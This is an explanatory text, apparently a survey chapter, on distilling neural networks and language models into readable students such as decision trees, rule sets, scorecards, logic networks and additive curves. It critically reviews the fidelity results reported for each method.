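A network can also help choose the student's training cases without supplying the labels. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, keep the true outcomes as targets and use the teacher only to measure how uncertain its prediction is for each training case. A search program then tries different sampling schemes, such as one that favours borrowers for whom the teacher's prediction is uncertain, or one that mixes them with easier cases. For each scheme, the program fits a small model to the sample and checks its accuracy on separate data with the original distribution. The search adjusts seven numbers, regardless of how many variables the data has.

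On an artificial two-class problem, a decision tree of depth five had an F1 score of 0.63 when fitted to the original data and 0.77 when fitted to the chosen sample. The teacher, a large ensemble of trees, scored 0.84.

Fitting on one range and testing on another could only harm the straight line, because a least-squares program always finds the best line for its data. A tree can benefit from such a mismatch because a tree-growing program doesn't always find the best tree. It picks one question at a time and never revises its earlier choices. A tree five questions deep can have 32 leaves, but Ghose and Ravindran observe that such programs rarely use them all. Extra cases near the boundary between the classes can lead the program to better questions. Ghose and Ravindran found that this advantage disappears once the model is large enough, and that sampling only the most uncertain cases is often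 not the best scheme.

They report large relative improvements on real data sets, occasionally above 100%, but two features of the experiments make the method look better than it is. The search includes the original distribution as an option, so the lowest improvement they report is zero. The largest percentages can also come from very small models with poor starting scores. Most of their teachers were collections of decision trees, so the experiments provide little evidence about deep networks.

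### Variables that mean something

A loan record already consists of variables that people understand, but pictures and texts don't. In Liu and colleagues' trees for handwritten digits, each question tested the brightness of a single pixel. A person can follow ten of these questions to a prediction without learning anything about what makes a 7 look like a 7. Word counts are better variables for text, but a tree that checks only for "great" will classify "not great" as positive.

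The student therefore needs an intermediate step that turns the raw input x into a few meaningful variables, c(x):

f(x) ≈ g(c(x))

A person has to understand both parts. A short rule g is of little use if nobody can tell when its variables are true.

People can define the variables themselves. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews methods for finding human concepts inside image networks. A concept is anything people can describe in ordinary language and mark in an example, such as "striped", "wooden" or "bearded". To detect "striped", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, runs them through the network, and records the activity in one hidden layer. The researcher then trains a linear model to separate the two groups using that activity. The direction it finds in the layer is the *concept vector*, and a new picture's position along it gives a score for "striped",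 which a small decision tree could use as an input.

Every concept needs its own labelled examples, and the list of concepts may leave out something the network relies on. A good detector for stripes shows only that the layer contains information about stripes, but the network may not use that information in its decision.

*Concept bottleneck models* avoid this last problem by design. According to Schwalbe, they have a layer whose individual units learn to match chosen concepts. If the final decision depends only on that layer, the concepts must carry all the information the decision uses. But this requires building a new network, so it doesn't explain an existing one. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which the learned concepts did not match their intended meanings or leaked information about the label. For instance, a score of 0.83 for "has wings" might indicate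 one species of bird and 0.79 another, although both have wings. A reader would think the score only described wings, when the final step was using it to identify the species.

Language models can reduce the work of defining concepts. An auditor could ask one to write twenty yes-or-no questions about applicants' letters, such as whether the writer mentions a steady job, and to answer them for every letter. A tree that used those answers as inputs would be easy to read, and people could check a sample of the answers against the letters. But the language model is itself opaque, and people couldn't tell from the tree alone if it had misjudged what counts as a steady job.

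### Rules from inside a language model

J-Miner takes its variables from the teacher's own hidden layers. The teachers in its main tests are small language models that Gao and colleagues trained further to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The method works as follows:

1. At each position in the text and in each of the later layers, translate the hidden activity into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The translation uses an estimate of how activity in that layer affects the final layer.
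2. Keep the three words with the highest scores. The variable "bad" is 1 if "bad" is among the top three anywhere in the text, and 0 otherwise.
3. Discard rare words and words that name the task or its classes. Rank the rest by how much more often they occur when the teacher predicts one class than when it predicts the other.
4. Take the first 16 words and fit a scorecard to the teacher's hard labels. Each variable adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the sign of the total decides the class.

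The table gives the percentage of held-out texts on which the scorecard matched the teacher. The last column is for scorecards that use 16 words present in the text.

| Task | 1 variable | 16 variables | 32 variables | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 92.3 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 78.7 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 61.0 |
| Film reviews | 76.0 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 69.8 |
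| Sentiment | 69.8 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 62.3 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 71.7 |

Doubling the number of variables from 16 to 32 raises average fidelity by only about one percentage point, and most of that gain comes from sarcasm and formality. The choice of variables accounts for nearly all the fidelity. When Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the points to the true classes instead of the teacher's labels, average fidelity was still 88.7%.

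The names of the variables are misleading, however. On average, the word that names a variable appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where that variable is on. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is on because of "soooo", and in another text "hate" is on because of "dark" and "shameless". Scorecards that count a variable only when its word is in the text match the teacher 63.3% of the time, which is worse than ordinary word-spotting. Gao and colleagues say that the names stand for events inside the model and do not have their ordinary meanings. A person with the scorecard and the text could not work out which variables are on, and so could not apply the rule by hand.

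There is some evidence that the variables pick out relevant parts of the text, but they are far from a dependable guide to what the teacher responds to. Gao and colleagues deleted the words where the most influential variable was on and checked whether the teacher's score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. It did so for about 61% of the texts they could test, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words.

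The variables might also encode the teacher's verdict while being labelled as something else, which would make high fidelity easy to achieve. A test of layer 14, the earliest layer used, is partial evidence against this. Gao and colleagues read a verdict directly from that layer on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, and it agreed with the final verdict only 55% to 60% of the time, while scorecards built from the same layer reached 83% to 89% agreement. But they read the verdict at the end of the prompt and the variables at positions within the text, so those positions could still contain an early form of the verdict.

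Readable names may slightly reduce fidelity. On four of the tasks, fidelity averaged 91.7% with unnamed variables from a separately trained set of internal features. It averaged 90.8% with a more direct translation into words, which had complete English words as names for only 24 of its 64 variables. With J-Miner's translation, which had them for 63 of 64, it averaged 89.9%.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the teacher. With the predicted values, the scorecard's verdicts matched the teacher's 91.1% of the time, more often than with the real values. Extra training on the teacher's soft labels raised the agreement to 93.3% but made the network's predictions of the variables less accurate. It got all 16 right for only 17% of the texts. The scorecard had not changed, so the improvement came from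 wrong values that pushed the total towards the teacher's verdict.

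## Decision trees and rules as students

A program that fits decision trees to data can fit them to a network's labels without changes. But a network can also label new inputs while the tree is growing, and Craven and Shavlik designed their program TREPAN to use these labels.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

1. Replace the recorded class of each training case with the network's class. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
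2. Give each leaf a score of reach × (1 − fidelity), and pick the leaf with the highest score.
3. Generate new cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, and label them with the network. Continue until there are at least 1,000 cases, counting the real ones.
4. Find the question that best separates the network's classes in these cases, and split the leaf.
5. Query the network again in each new leaf. If nearly all the answers are the same class, leave that leaf alone from then on.
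6. Return to step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 questions.

In step 2, reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree matches the network. The score is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. Suppose 40% of loan applicants reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. This order matters because the tree's size is limited. A program that finished one branch before starting the next, as most tree programs do, could hit the limit before it reached the worst leaves.

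In step 3, TREPAN generates cases by drawing each variable separately from its distribution in the training data. The cases satisfy the conditions on the path, but they can still include the impossible combinations of values that later methods try to avoid.

The questions in step 4 can combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* question lists n conditions and is true if at least m of them hold, such as "at least two of these: income above 30,000, no missed payments, owns a home". A tree with one condition per question needs five questions to express this. TREPAN first finds the best single condition. It then tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and keeps a change if it separates the classes better.

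In step 5, "nearly all" means that the most common class makes up at least 95% of the cases in the leaf. TREPAN keeps querying the network until this holds with 95% confidence. If every answer is the same, that takes about 59 queries, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Craven and Shavlik's results on four problems are below. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
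|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees are more complex than their number of questions suggests, because an m-of-n question contains several conditions and takes longer to read. The TREPAN tree for protein-coding DNA has 36 conditions, far fewer than the C4.5 tree's 155. But the TREPAN trees for promoters average 23.8 conditions, about twice as many as the C4.5 trees.

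The m-of-n questions do not explain most of the gain in accuracy. Craven and Shavlik also tested ID2-of-3, a program that uses such questions but learns from the true classes. On heart disease it scored 74.6%, which is 3.6 points above C4.5 and 7.2 below TREPAN. On promoters it did slightly worse than C4.5.

The promoter tree has the lowest fidelity, disagreeing with the network on 14.3% of sequences. It matched the true classes more often than it matched the network, and the three percentages imply that it was right in about 40% of the disagreements. The tree would be a reasonable replacement for the network, but it describes the network poorly.

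### Soft decision trees

For pictures, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used soft trees, whose questions weigh all the pixels at once. Each question i has a *filter* wᵢ, which contains one weight per pixel, and a constant bᵢ. The probability of going right at that question is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A larger β pushes this probability closer to 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives Pₗ(x), the probability that input x arrives at leaf ℓ. The leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, which come from adjustable numbers φ:

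Qₗₖ = exp(φₗₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φₗⱼ)

Here k is a class, such as the digit 7. If T is the target distribution over classes, the loss for one input is the cross-entropy at each leaf, weighted by the probability of arriving there:

L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ

(The formula printed in the paper takes a further logarithm of this sum, which is undefined because the sum is negative. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

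TREPAN fixes each question before it considers the next, whereas Frosst and Hinton chose the size of the tree in advance and adjusted all its weights together. Training tended to get stuck when a question sent almost every input the same way. They therefore added a penalty:

C = −λ Σᵢ [½ log αᵢ + ½ log(1 − αᵢ)]

αᵢ is the average probability of going right among the inputs that reach question i, so the penalty is smallest when they divide evenly. Frosst and Hinton halved λ at each level down the tree, because a question near the bottom may have good reason to divide its few inputs unevenly.

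The soft-label trees learned from targets that combined the true classes with the teacher's probabilities. The trees were eight questions deep, or nine for Letter, a data set of measurements of printed capital letters.

| Task | Tree trained on true classes | Tree trained with soft labels | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
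| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The soft labels closed about half the gap to the teacher on digits but only a sixth on Letter. The soft trees were also more accurate than Liu and colleagues' ordinary trees with ten questions per path, by about 10 percentage points on digits and 7 on Connect4. Most of the improvement on digits therefore comes from the more flexible questions.

### Can a person read a path of filters?

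Frosst and Hinton use the prediction of the most probable leaf, so the explanation is just the list of filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve every filter in the tree.

"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" gives two examples of filters that people can interpret. In a small tree for digits, one filter separates 3 from 8 by detecting ink in the two gaps that would be closed to turn a 3 into an 8. The top filter in the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre.

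Both examples depend on displaying the filter as a picture. The measurements in Letter have no spatial layout, so a filter there is only a list of weights. Even on digits, a filter has 784 weights, and the branch depends on their combined effect. A faint stroke in an important place can have the same effect as a dark one somewhere else. A person can see roughly what the filter responds to, but usually can't work out which way a borderline digit will go.

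The most probable path may also account for less than half the probability. If the likelier branch at each of eight questions has a probability of 0.9, the whole path has a probability of only 0.43.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) is more critical of soft trees trained for bridge maintenance. It groups them with neural networks as models with little or no interpretability, although they needed only a little over 400 parameters. Frosst and Hinton's trees for classifying digits are far larger, with up to 255 filters of 784 weights each. These trees are easier to follow than the networks used to train them, but a lender could not give a refused applicant a path of filters as the reason.

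### Rule sets

Each path from the root of an ordinary decision tree to a leaf is a rule that joins the path's conditions with "and". Joining all the paths that end in the same class with "or" gives one formula for that class. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes a method that does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

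Other programs learn rules directly. A *rule list* is a chain of the form "if … else if … else". It can be short, but each rule applies only when none of the rules above it apply. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about a rule list and a larger tree with 31 nodes, both extracted from the diabetes model. The students did better with the tree. On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. Most patients and loan applicants would probably find both harder to use than these students did.

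The tree also revealed a flaw in the teacher. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those whose records listed nail fungus, or one of several other unrelated conditions, as low risk for diabetes. A doctor suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor and received advice on prevention. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the teacher and the data. Using the model to decide who needs preventive care would have excluded some of the patients who were benefiting from that care.

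A *decision set* avoids the chain by using unordered rules, but two rules can apply to the same case and give different answers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, tried to limit such conflicts with two-level sets. An outer condition defines a group, such as "applicants who rent", and inner rules describe the network's behaviour within that group. A user can choose the variables for the outer conditions, for example to see how the network treats different age groups.

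Their program, BETA, takes a list of common conditions in the data and searches for a combination of rules. It rewards agreement with the network and the number of cases that the rules cover. It penalizes overlapping rules, long rules and inner rules that repeat a variable from the outer condition. The user sets firm limits on the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Cases that no rule covers get the class that the network predicts most often for them.

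BETA's search is mathematically guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible total reward, but this ensures almost nothing about fidelity. BETA calculates the reward for agreement as a large constant minus the number of mismatches. With 100 candidate outer conditions and 100 inner ones, the constant is 10,000 times the number of records, while ten rules can produce at most ten mismatches per record. Ten rules that were wrong about every record would therefore still receive 99.9% of the maximum reward for agreement.

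Lakkaraju and colleagues used BETA to approximate a five-layer network that diagnosed depression, with data on about 33,000 people. BETA's rule sets matched the network more often than those of the other methods they tested with the same number of rules.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. A rule applies when a text contains two concepts that point to opposite verdicts, and it specifies which concept prevails. The rules matched one judge's verdicts in 71% to 98% of cases across five data sets, compared with 34% to 71% for an earlier method.

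### Searching for the best tree

TREPAN and most other tree programs choose one question at a time, which can fail badly when two questions are useful only together. Suppose a network approves applicants who either own a home or have a guarantor, but not those with both or neither. If the four combinations are equally common, either question alone produces groups that are half approved and half refused. A program that scores each question separately would find no benefit in either, although a tree with three questions would match the network perfectly.

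*Optimal-tree solvers* search over whole trees instead. Vidal and Ferry point out that someone could use these solvers unchanged, with the teacher's answers in place of the true classes. The solver would then look for the student g that minimizes

L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here L measures disagreement with the teacher h, R measures the size of the student, and λ sets how much agreement is worth giving up for a smaller model. The same approach works for rule lists and decision sets, and the user can add requirements, such as never predicting a lower chance of repayment for a higher income.

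If the search finishes, it proves that no permitted student does better, but only on the labelled inputs. The search can be very slow because finding the smallest suitable tree is computationally hard. Vidal and Ferry suggest the search as a possibility but do not report how much fidelity it adds.

A student can also be smaller if it need not handle every case. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which a short rule list decides the cases it covers and passes the rest to the opaque model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) gradually builds this division for a language model that supervises an automated system and chooses how the system should recover from problems. A rule starts with few conditions and gains another only when the language model gives an answer that contradicts it. The tree acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends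 everything else to the language model. The rules stay short, but only the cases they cover get a readable explanation.

### Networks of logic gates

A *differentiable logic network* is a newer kind of rule-based student. It first turns each numeric input into yes-or-no conditions, such as "income above 30,000". Layers of logic gates then combine these conditions two at a time, with operations such as "and" and "or". The network counts how many of the final gates connected to each class are on and predicts the class with the highest count.

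Gates are either on or off, so they can't be trained directly by the usual small adjustments to weights. During training, each gate is therefore a weighted mixture of possible operations applied to a weighted mixture of possible inputs. Training alternates between choosing the operations and choosing the connections, and at the end each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted options.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained such students on a mixture of soft labels and true classes. They hoped soft labels would help because the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Their teachers were small three-layer networks. They tried four variants on 20 data sets. The variants differed in how they set the temperature and the weight on the teacher's labels, and in which training phases used those labels.

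They report improvements of up to 15.55 percentage points, the largest on a liver disease data set. On 17 of the 20 data sets, the best of the four variants beat ordinary training. But picking the best variant for each data set after seeing the test scores makes distillation look better than it is. Based on their figures, the average score over all 20 data sets was 76.9% for ordinary training, between 76.4% and 77.9% for the four variants, and 85.5% for the teachers. The variant with the highest average beat ordinary training on eleven data sets and did worse on nine, and most of its advantage came from the liver data. Distillation may be worth trying for a logic network, but these results are weak evidence that it usually helps.

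Suh and Jha measured accuracy but not agreement with the teacher, so their results also don't show how well a logic network describes its teacher. On three data sets, the best student was more accurate than its teacher, which means their predictions sometimes differed.

Some of these networks are small enough to trace by hand. One that diagnoses hepatitis C uses four of the twelve available measurements. For one patient, eight gates counted towards "disease" and seven towards "healthy". Suh and Jha trace the diagnosis to the levels of three enzymes: alkaline phosphatase above 40.62, AST below 55.09 and GGT below 36.22. Liver disease usually raises AST and GGT, so a doctor would have good reason to question this rule, even though the diagnosis was correct. Other students are much larger, such as one for classifying eye movements that performs about 1,900 operations.

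### Trees with a formula in each leaf

An ordinary tree predicts the same value for everyone in a leaf, so it needs many leaves to follow a steady slope. A *model-based tree* fits a small formula in each leaf instead, usually a weighted sum of the variables:

θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

A lender's tree might first split renters from owners, then use a separate formula for each group. The splits only have to handle *interactions*, where the effect of one variable depends on another.

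*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four programs for growing such trees. SLIM tries every possible split, fits a formula on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total error. MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to choose the variable along which the current formula's weights change most, then look for a split point on that variable. GUIDE chooses the variable by testing for patterns in the formula's errors.

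In one experiment, the true function was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with each variable spread evenly between −1 and 1. The last term is an interaction that changes smoothly, and its effect on fidelity is easy to calculate. A single formula can reproduce the first two terms, which make up 85% of the variance. If the tree cuts the range of x₃ into k equal slices, each leaf can treat x₃ as constant, and the share of variance that it fails to match is

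0.15 / k²

Two leaves should therefore match 96.3% of the variance and sixteen should match 99.9%. SLIM's results were almost identical to these predictions when the teacher was a linear model that included the interaction. With a teacher made of many decision trees, SLIM matched 96.3% of the variance with an average of 2.3 leaves and 99.1% with 14.3.

Each doubling of the number of leaves removes three-quarters of the remaining mismatch, but the first doubling gains only 11 percentage points and later ones gain much less. A tree with sixteen leaves and four numbers per leaf also uses 64 numbers to replace a formula with three terms. When interactions are smooth, Herbinger and colleagues advise considering models that add up curves and pairwise terms instead.

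Abrupt interactions suit these trees better. In another experiment, the effect of x₂ depended on a yes-or-no variable and on whether x₁ was above its average, so a tree with four leaves could describe the function exactly. When the teacher was the tree ensemble, SLIM and GUIDE always produced trees with four leaves. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ itself, and produced trees with more leaves and lower fidelity.

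### How much agreement does a larger tree buy?

Within a single problem, a larger student usually matches its teacher more closely, but many real networks need trees too large for anyone to understand as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees for a group of cooperating agents that contained about 1,800 questions when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. A program can still check trees this large for errors, and a person can still follow a single path through one.

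A larger student does not necessarily agree with the network more often, either. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained students to copy a network that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 99 questions chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, but a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total did so in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this happened because they labeled each situation with three actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities. The collection may have averaged over these inconsistent labels, while the single tree learned the most common one.

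Better input variables can make a tree agree with the network more often without making the tree larger. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained models to predict whether an equation of the form x⁵ + Ax⁴ + Bx³ + Cx² + Dx + E = 0 has one, three or five real solutions. Given only the coefficients, a network reached 84.3% accuracy (averaged over the three classes) and a decision tree 59.9%. They then gave a network 63 variables calculated from the theory of such equations. A tree trained on that network's labels matched its predictions on 98.9% of new equations.

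Almost all of the tree's predictions depended on one of those variables, the number of times the curve of the equation's left side changes sign from one turning point to the next. The tree predicted one solution for no changes, three for one change, and five for two or more. This rule owes more to the people who supplied the variable than to the network. A tree fitted to the true classes, with the same variable and the coefficients, scored 84.2%, and the student scored 84.6%.

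The rule is also short enough to check, and it is wrong. It predicts five solutions when there are two changes of sign, but there are always three in that case. For example, x⁵ − x⁴ − 5.9x³ + 4.3x² + 8.2x = 0 has only three real solutions, −2, −1 and 0, although the curve changes sign twice across its four turning points, which are above zero, below, above and above. Including the curve's signs at the far left and far right would fix the rule, because the number of changes would then equal the number of solutions, provided the curve never touches zero without crossing it.

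## Sums of curves as students

An *additive model* can follow a steady slope without the many leaves that a tree would need. It has one curve for each input variable and adds up their heights:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a constant and hᵢ is a *feature curve*, a function of variable i alone that can have any shape. Statisticians call the whole sum a generalized additive model, or GAM. Moving a constant from one curve to another would not change any prediction, so programs usually shift each curve to average zero over the data. The constant h₀ is then the average prediction.

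Suppose a lender has fitted three curves to a network's logit for repayment. One borrower's prediction looks like this:

| Term | Borrower's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.5 |
| Income | 24,000 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | 3 | −1.9 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 0.2 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

A logit of −1.0 corresponds to a 27% chance of repayment. The missed payments lowered it the most. If the income curve has a height of 0.3 at 45,000, the same borrower with that income would have a logit of 0.1 and a 52% chance of repayment. The lender can also check a whole curve for sudden jumps or stretches that slope the wrong way.

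The curves are easy to use because an income of 24,000 contributes −0.8 whatever the borrower's other details. This is also the model's main limitation, since a network can score the same income differently for renters and owners.

### Fitting the curves to a network

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained additive models to copy neural networks. Their program chooses the curves that minimize the average squared difference from the network's output F over T training records:

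L = (1/T) Σₜ [F(xᵗ) − (h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢᵗ))]²

F is the network's score when it predicts a number and its logit when it predicts a class. Logits suit an additive student because they can take any value, whereas a sum of curves fitted to probabilities could go below 0 or above 1.

Tan and colleagues tried two kinds of curve. For the first, the program goes through the variables in turn, fits a small tree using only that variable to the current curves' remaining error, and adds the tree to that variable's curve. They averaged several such models to reduce chance variation. The second kind is a *spline*, a chain of smoothly joined cubic pieces, with a penalty for bending too much.

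They compared these students with three other ways of getting one curve per variable out of a network:

- *Partial dependence* sets a variable to the same value in every record, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values.
- *Shapley values* divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the variables. Each variable's share is its average effect when the variables are revealed one at a time, over all possible orders. Averaging the shares of all records with the same value gives a curve.
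- The gradient method multiplies a variable's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to it, then averages in the same way.

The teachers were networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The five data sets cover bicycle rentals, a lending company's risk scores, telescope recordings, pneumonia patients and credit applications. The first table gives the root-mean-square difference between each set of curves and the network, so lower is better.

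| Data | Tree-based curves | Splines | Partial dependence | Shapley | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loans | 1.74 | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Telescope | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Credit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The second table compares the same curves with the true outcomes. The scores for bicycles and loans are root-mean-square errors (lower is better), and the other three are AUC in percent (higher is better).

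| Data | Network | Tree-based curves | Splines | Partial dependence | Shapley | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 6.04 |
| Telescope | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.58 | 82.78 | 88.98 | 80.95 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.12 | 82.15 | 82.31 | 81.88 |
| Credit | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.51 | 79.47 | 79.36 | 79.28 |

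The distilled curves matched the network most closely on all five data sets, as expected, since only they were trained to match it. Their advantage is large on loans and telescope recordings and small elsewhere. Shapley values do much better when each record keeps its own, with errors of 0.37 on bicycles and 1.99 on loans, close to the network's errors. Averaging them into curves discards the differences between records with the same feature value.

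The squared errors also show that almost everything the curves missed on bicycles was a real pattern. The network's squared error (0.14) and the squared mismatch between network and student (0.85) add up to 0.99, close to the student's squared error of 0.96. On loans, the same two quantities add up to 6.68, but the student's squared error is only 5.52, so some of the student's departures from the network corrected the network's mistakes.

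Students matched a simpler teacher more closely but were usually less accurate. On loans, using a teacher network with only eight hidden units reduced the mismatch from 1.74 to 1.15 but raised the student's error on the true scores from 2.35 to 2.82.

### Recovering patterns that only the network had seen

Doctors often sort a measurement into ranges, such as normal, mild fever and high fever. Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data in which ranges chosen by experts had replaced the exact measurements. They then fitted a student to the network's logits but gave it the exact measurements. The student's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate recovered the experts' cut-points, which the student had not been given. This was possible because the network received only the ranges, so a change in one of these measurements could alter its output only by crossing a cut-point.

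In a similar test, they added 1.0 to the bicycle-rental figure whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. A matching bump appeared in the student's humidity curve. Both tests are good evidence that the curves describe the network, but in both, the planted pattern depended on only one variable, so a single curve could represent it.

The curves also revealed an unplanned flaw in the network. The organizers of a competition that used the credit data had encouraged entrants to make predictions rise or fall steadily with 16 of the variables. The network's curves did so for 15, but the curve for months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing that variable in the records and querying the network again. The prediction rose for 70% of the records, so the curve matched the network's behavior for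 most applicants but not all.

### What a sum of curves leaves out

Suppose a network computes x₁ × x₂, and both inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best additive student can be worked out exactly. With independent inputs, the best curve for x₁ is the average output at each value of x₁, minus the overall average. The average of x₁x₂ for a fixed x₁ is x₁/2 and the overall average is 1/4, so

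h₁(x₁) = x₁/2 − 1/4
h₂(x₂) = x₂/2 − 1/4
g(x) = 1/4 + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) = x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4

The variance of the product is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. Each curve has a variance of 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48, so together they account for 1/24, or 6/144. The student therefore explains 6/7 of the variance, about 86%. It misses the term (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), which is largest in magnitude at the corners. When both inputs are 1, the network's output is 1 and the student's is 0.75.

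If the inputs instead range from −1 to 1, the average of x₁x₂ for any fixed x₁ is zero, so both curves are flat and the student explains none of the variance. Someone looking at these curves would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the output completely.

For two independent inputs that share a mean μ and a variance σ², the share explained is

2μ² / (2μ² + σ²)

Between 1 and 2, this is 98%. The amount of an interaction that the curves can capture therefore depends on the query distribution as well as the network.

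The same thing happened in one of Tan and colleagues' tests with artificial data. Their students' mismatch with the network was 0.07 to 0.08 when the true function was a sum of curves, and rose to 0.35 when three interactions were added to that function. One of these was x₁x₂, with inputs between −1 and 1. This product has a standard deviation of 1/3, so it accounts for about nine-tenths of the squared mismatch, but the curves for x₁ and x₂ looked the same as before. Another added term, |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, averages to 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃. This put a peak in the curve for x₄, which a reader can't distinguish from an effect of x₄ alone by looking at the plot.

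Bicycle rentals contain a more familiar interaction. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, but at weekends it peaks in the middle of the day. A sum of curves has only one curve for the hour, so it has to predict commuter peaks at weekends too.

The remedy is to add terms with two inputs:

g(x) = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read each pair term as a coloured grid, such as hour against type of day. Adding pairs cut the student's error on the bicycle data from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. But the 12 bicycle variables form 66 possible pairs, too many to read, so someone has to choose among them.

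Pairwise terms also make the curves ambiguous, because the same function can be divided between curves and grids in more than one way. For example, a model can represent the product x₁x₂ on [0, 1] as two rising curves plus a grid for (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), or as two flat curves plus a grid for x₁x₂, with identical predictions. A reader needs to know which convention the program used before concluding anything from a flat curve.

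### The revised paper and a test with readers

Tan, Hooker and colleagues later revised their paper under a more cautious title, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018). They still find that distilled curves are generally the most accurate additive explanation, but they now stress that a network with interactions has no unique additive explanation. Distillation, partial dependence and Shapley values divide the interactions among the curves differently, and the researchers consider all of these divisions valid.

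They also conclude that students with explicit interactions tend to be more accurate than curves alone, but their results only partly support this. Adding pairs helped on bicycles and loans and made practically no difference on the other three data sets. Decision trees beat the curves on bicycles (an error of 0.60 against 0.98) and telescope recordings but did worse on the rest. The accurate bicycle tree was probably too large to read, since a tree with 64 leaves still had an error of 1.0. On pneumonia and credit, even a weighted sum of a few variables scored 82.06 and 79.16, nearly as well as the network, so those two data sets are weak tests of how much of a complicated network a set of curves can reproduce.

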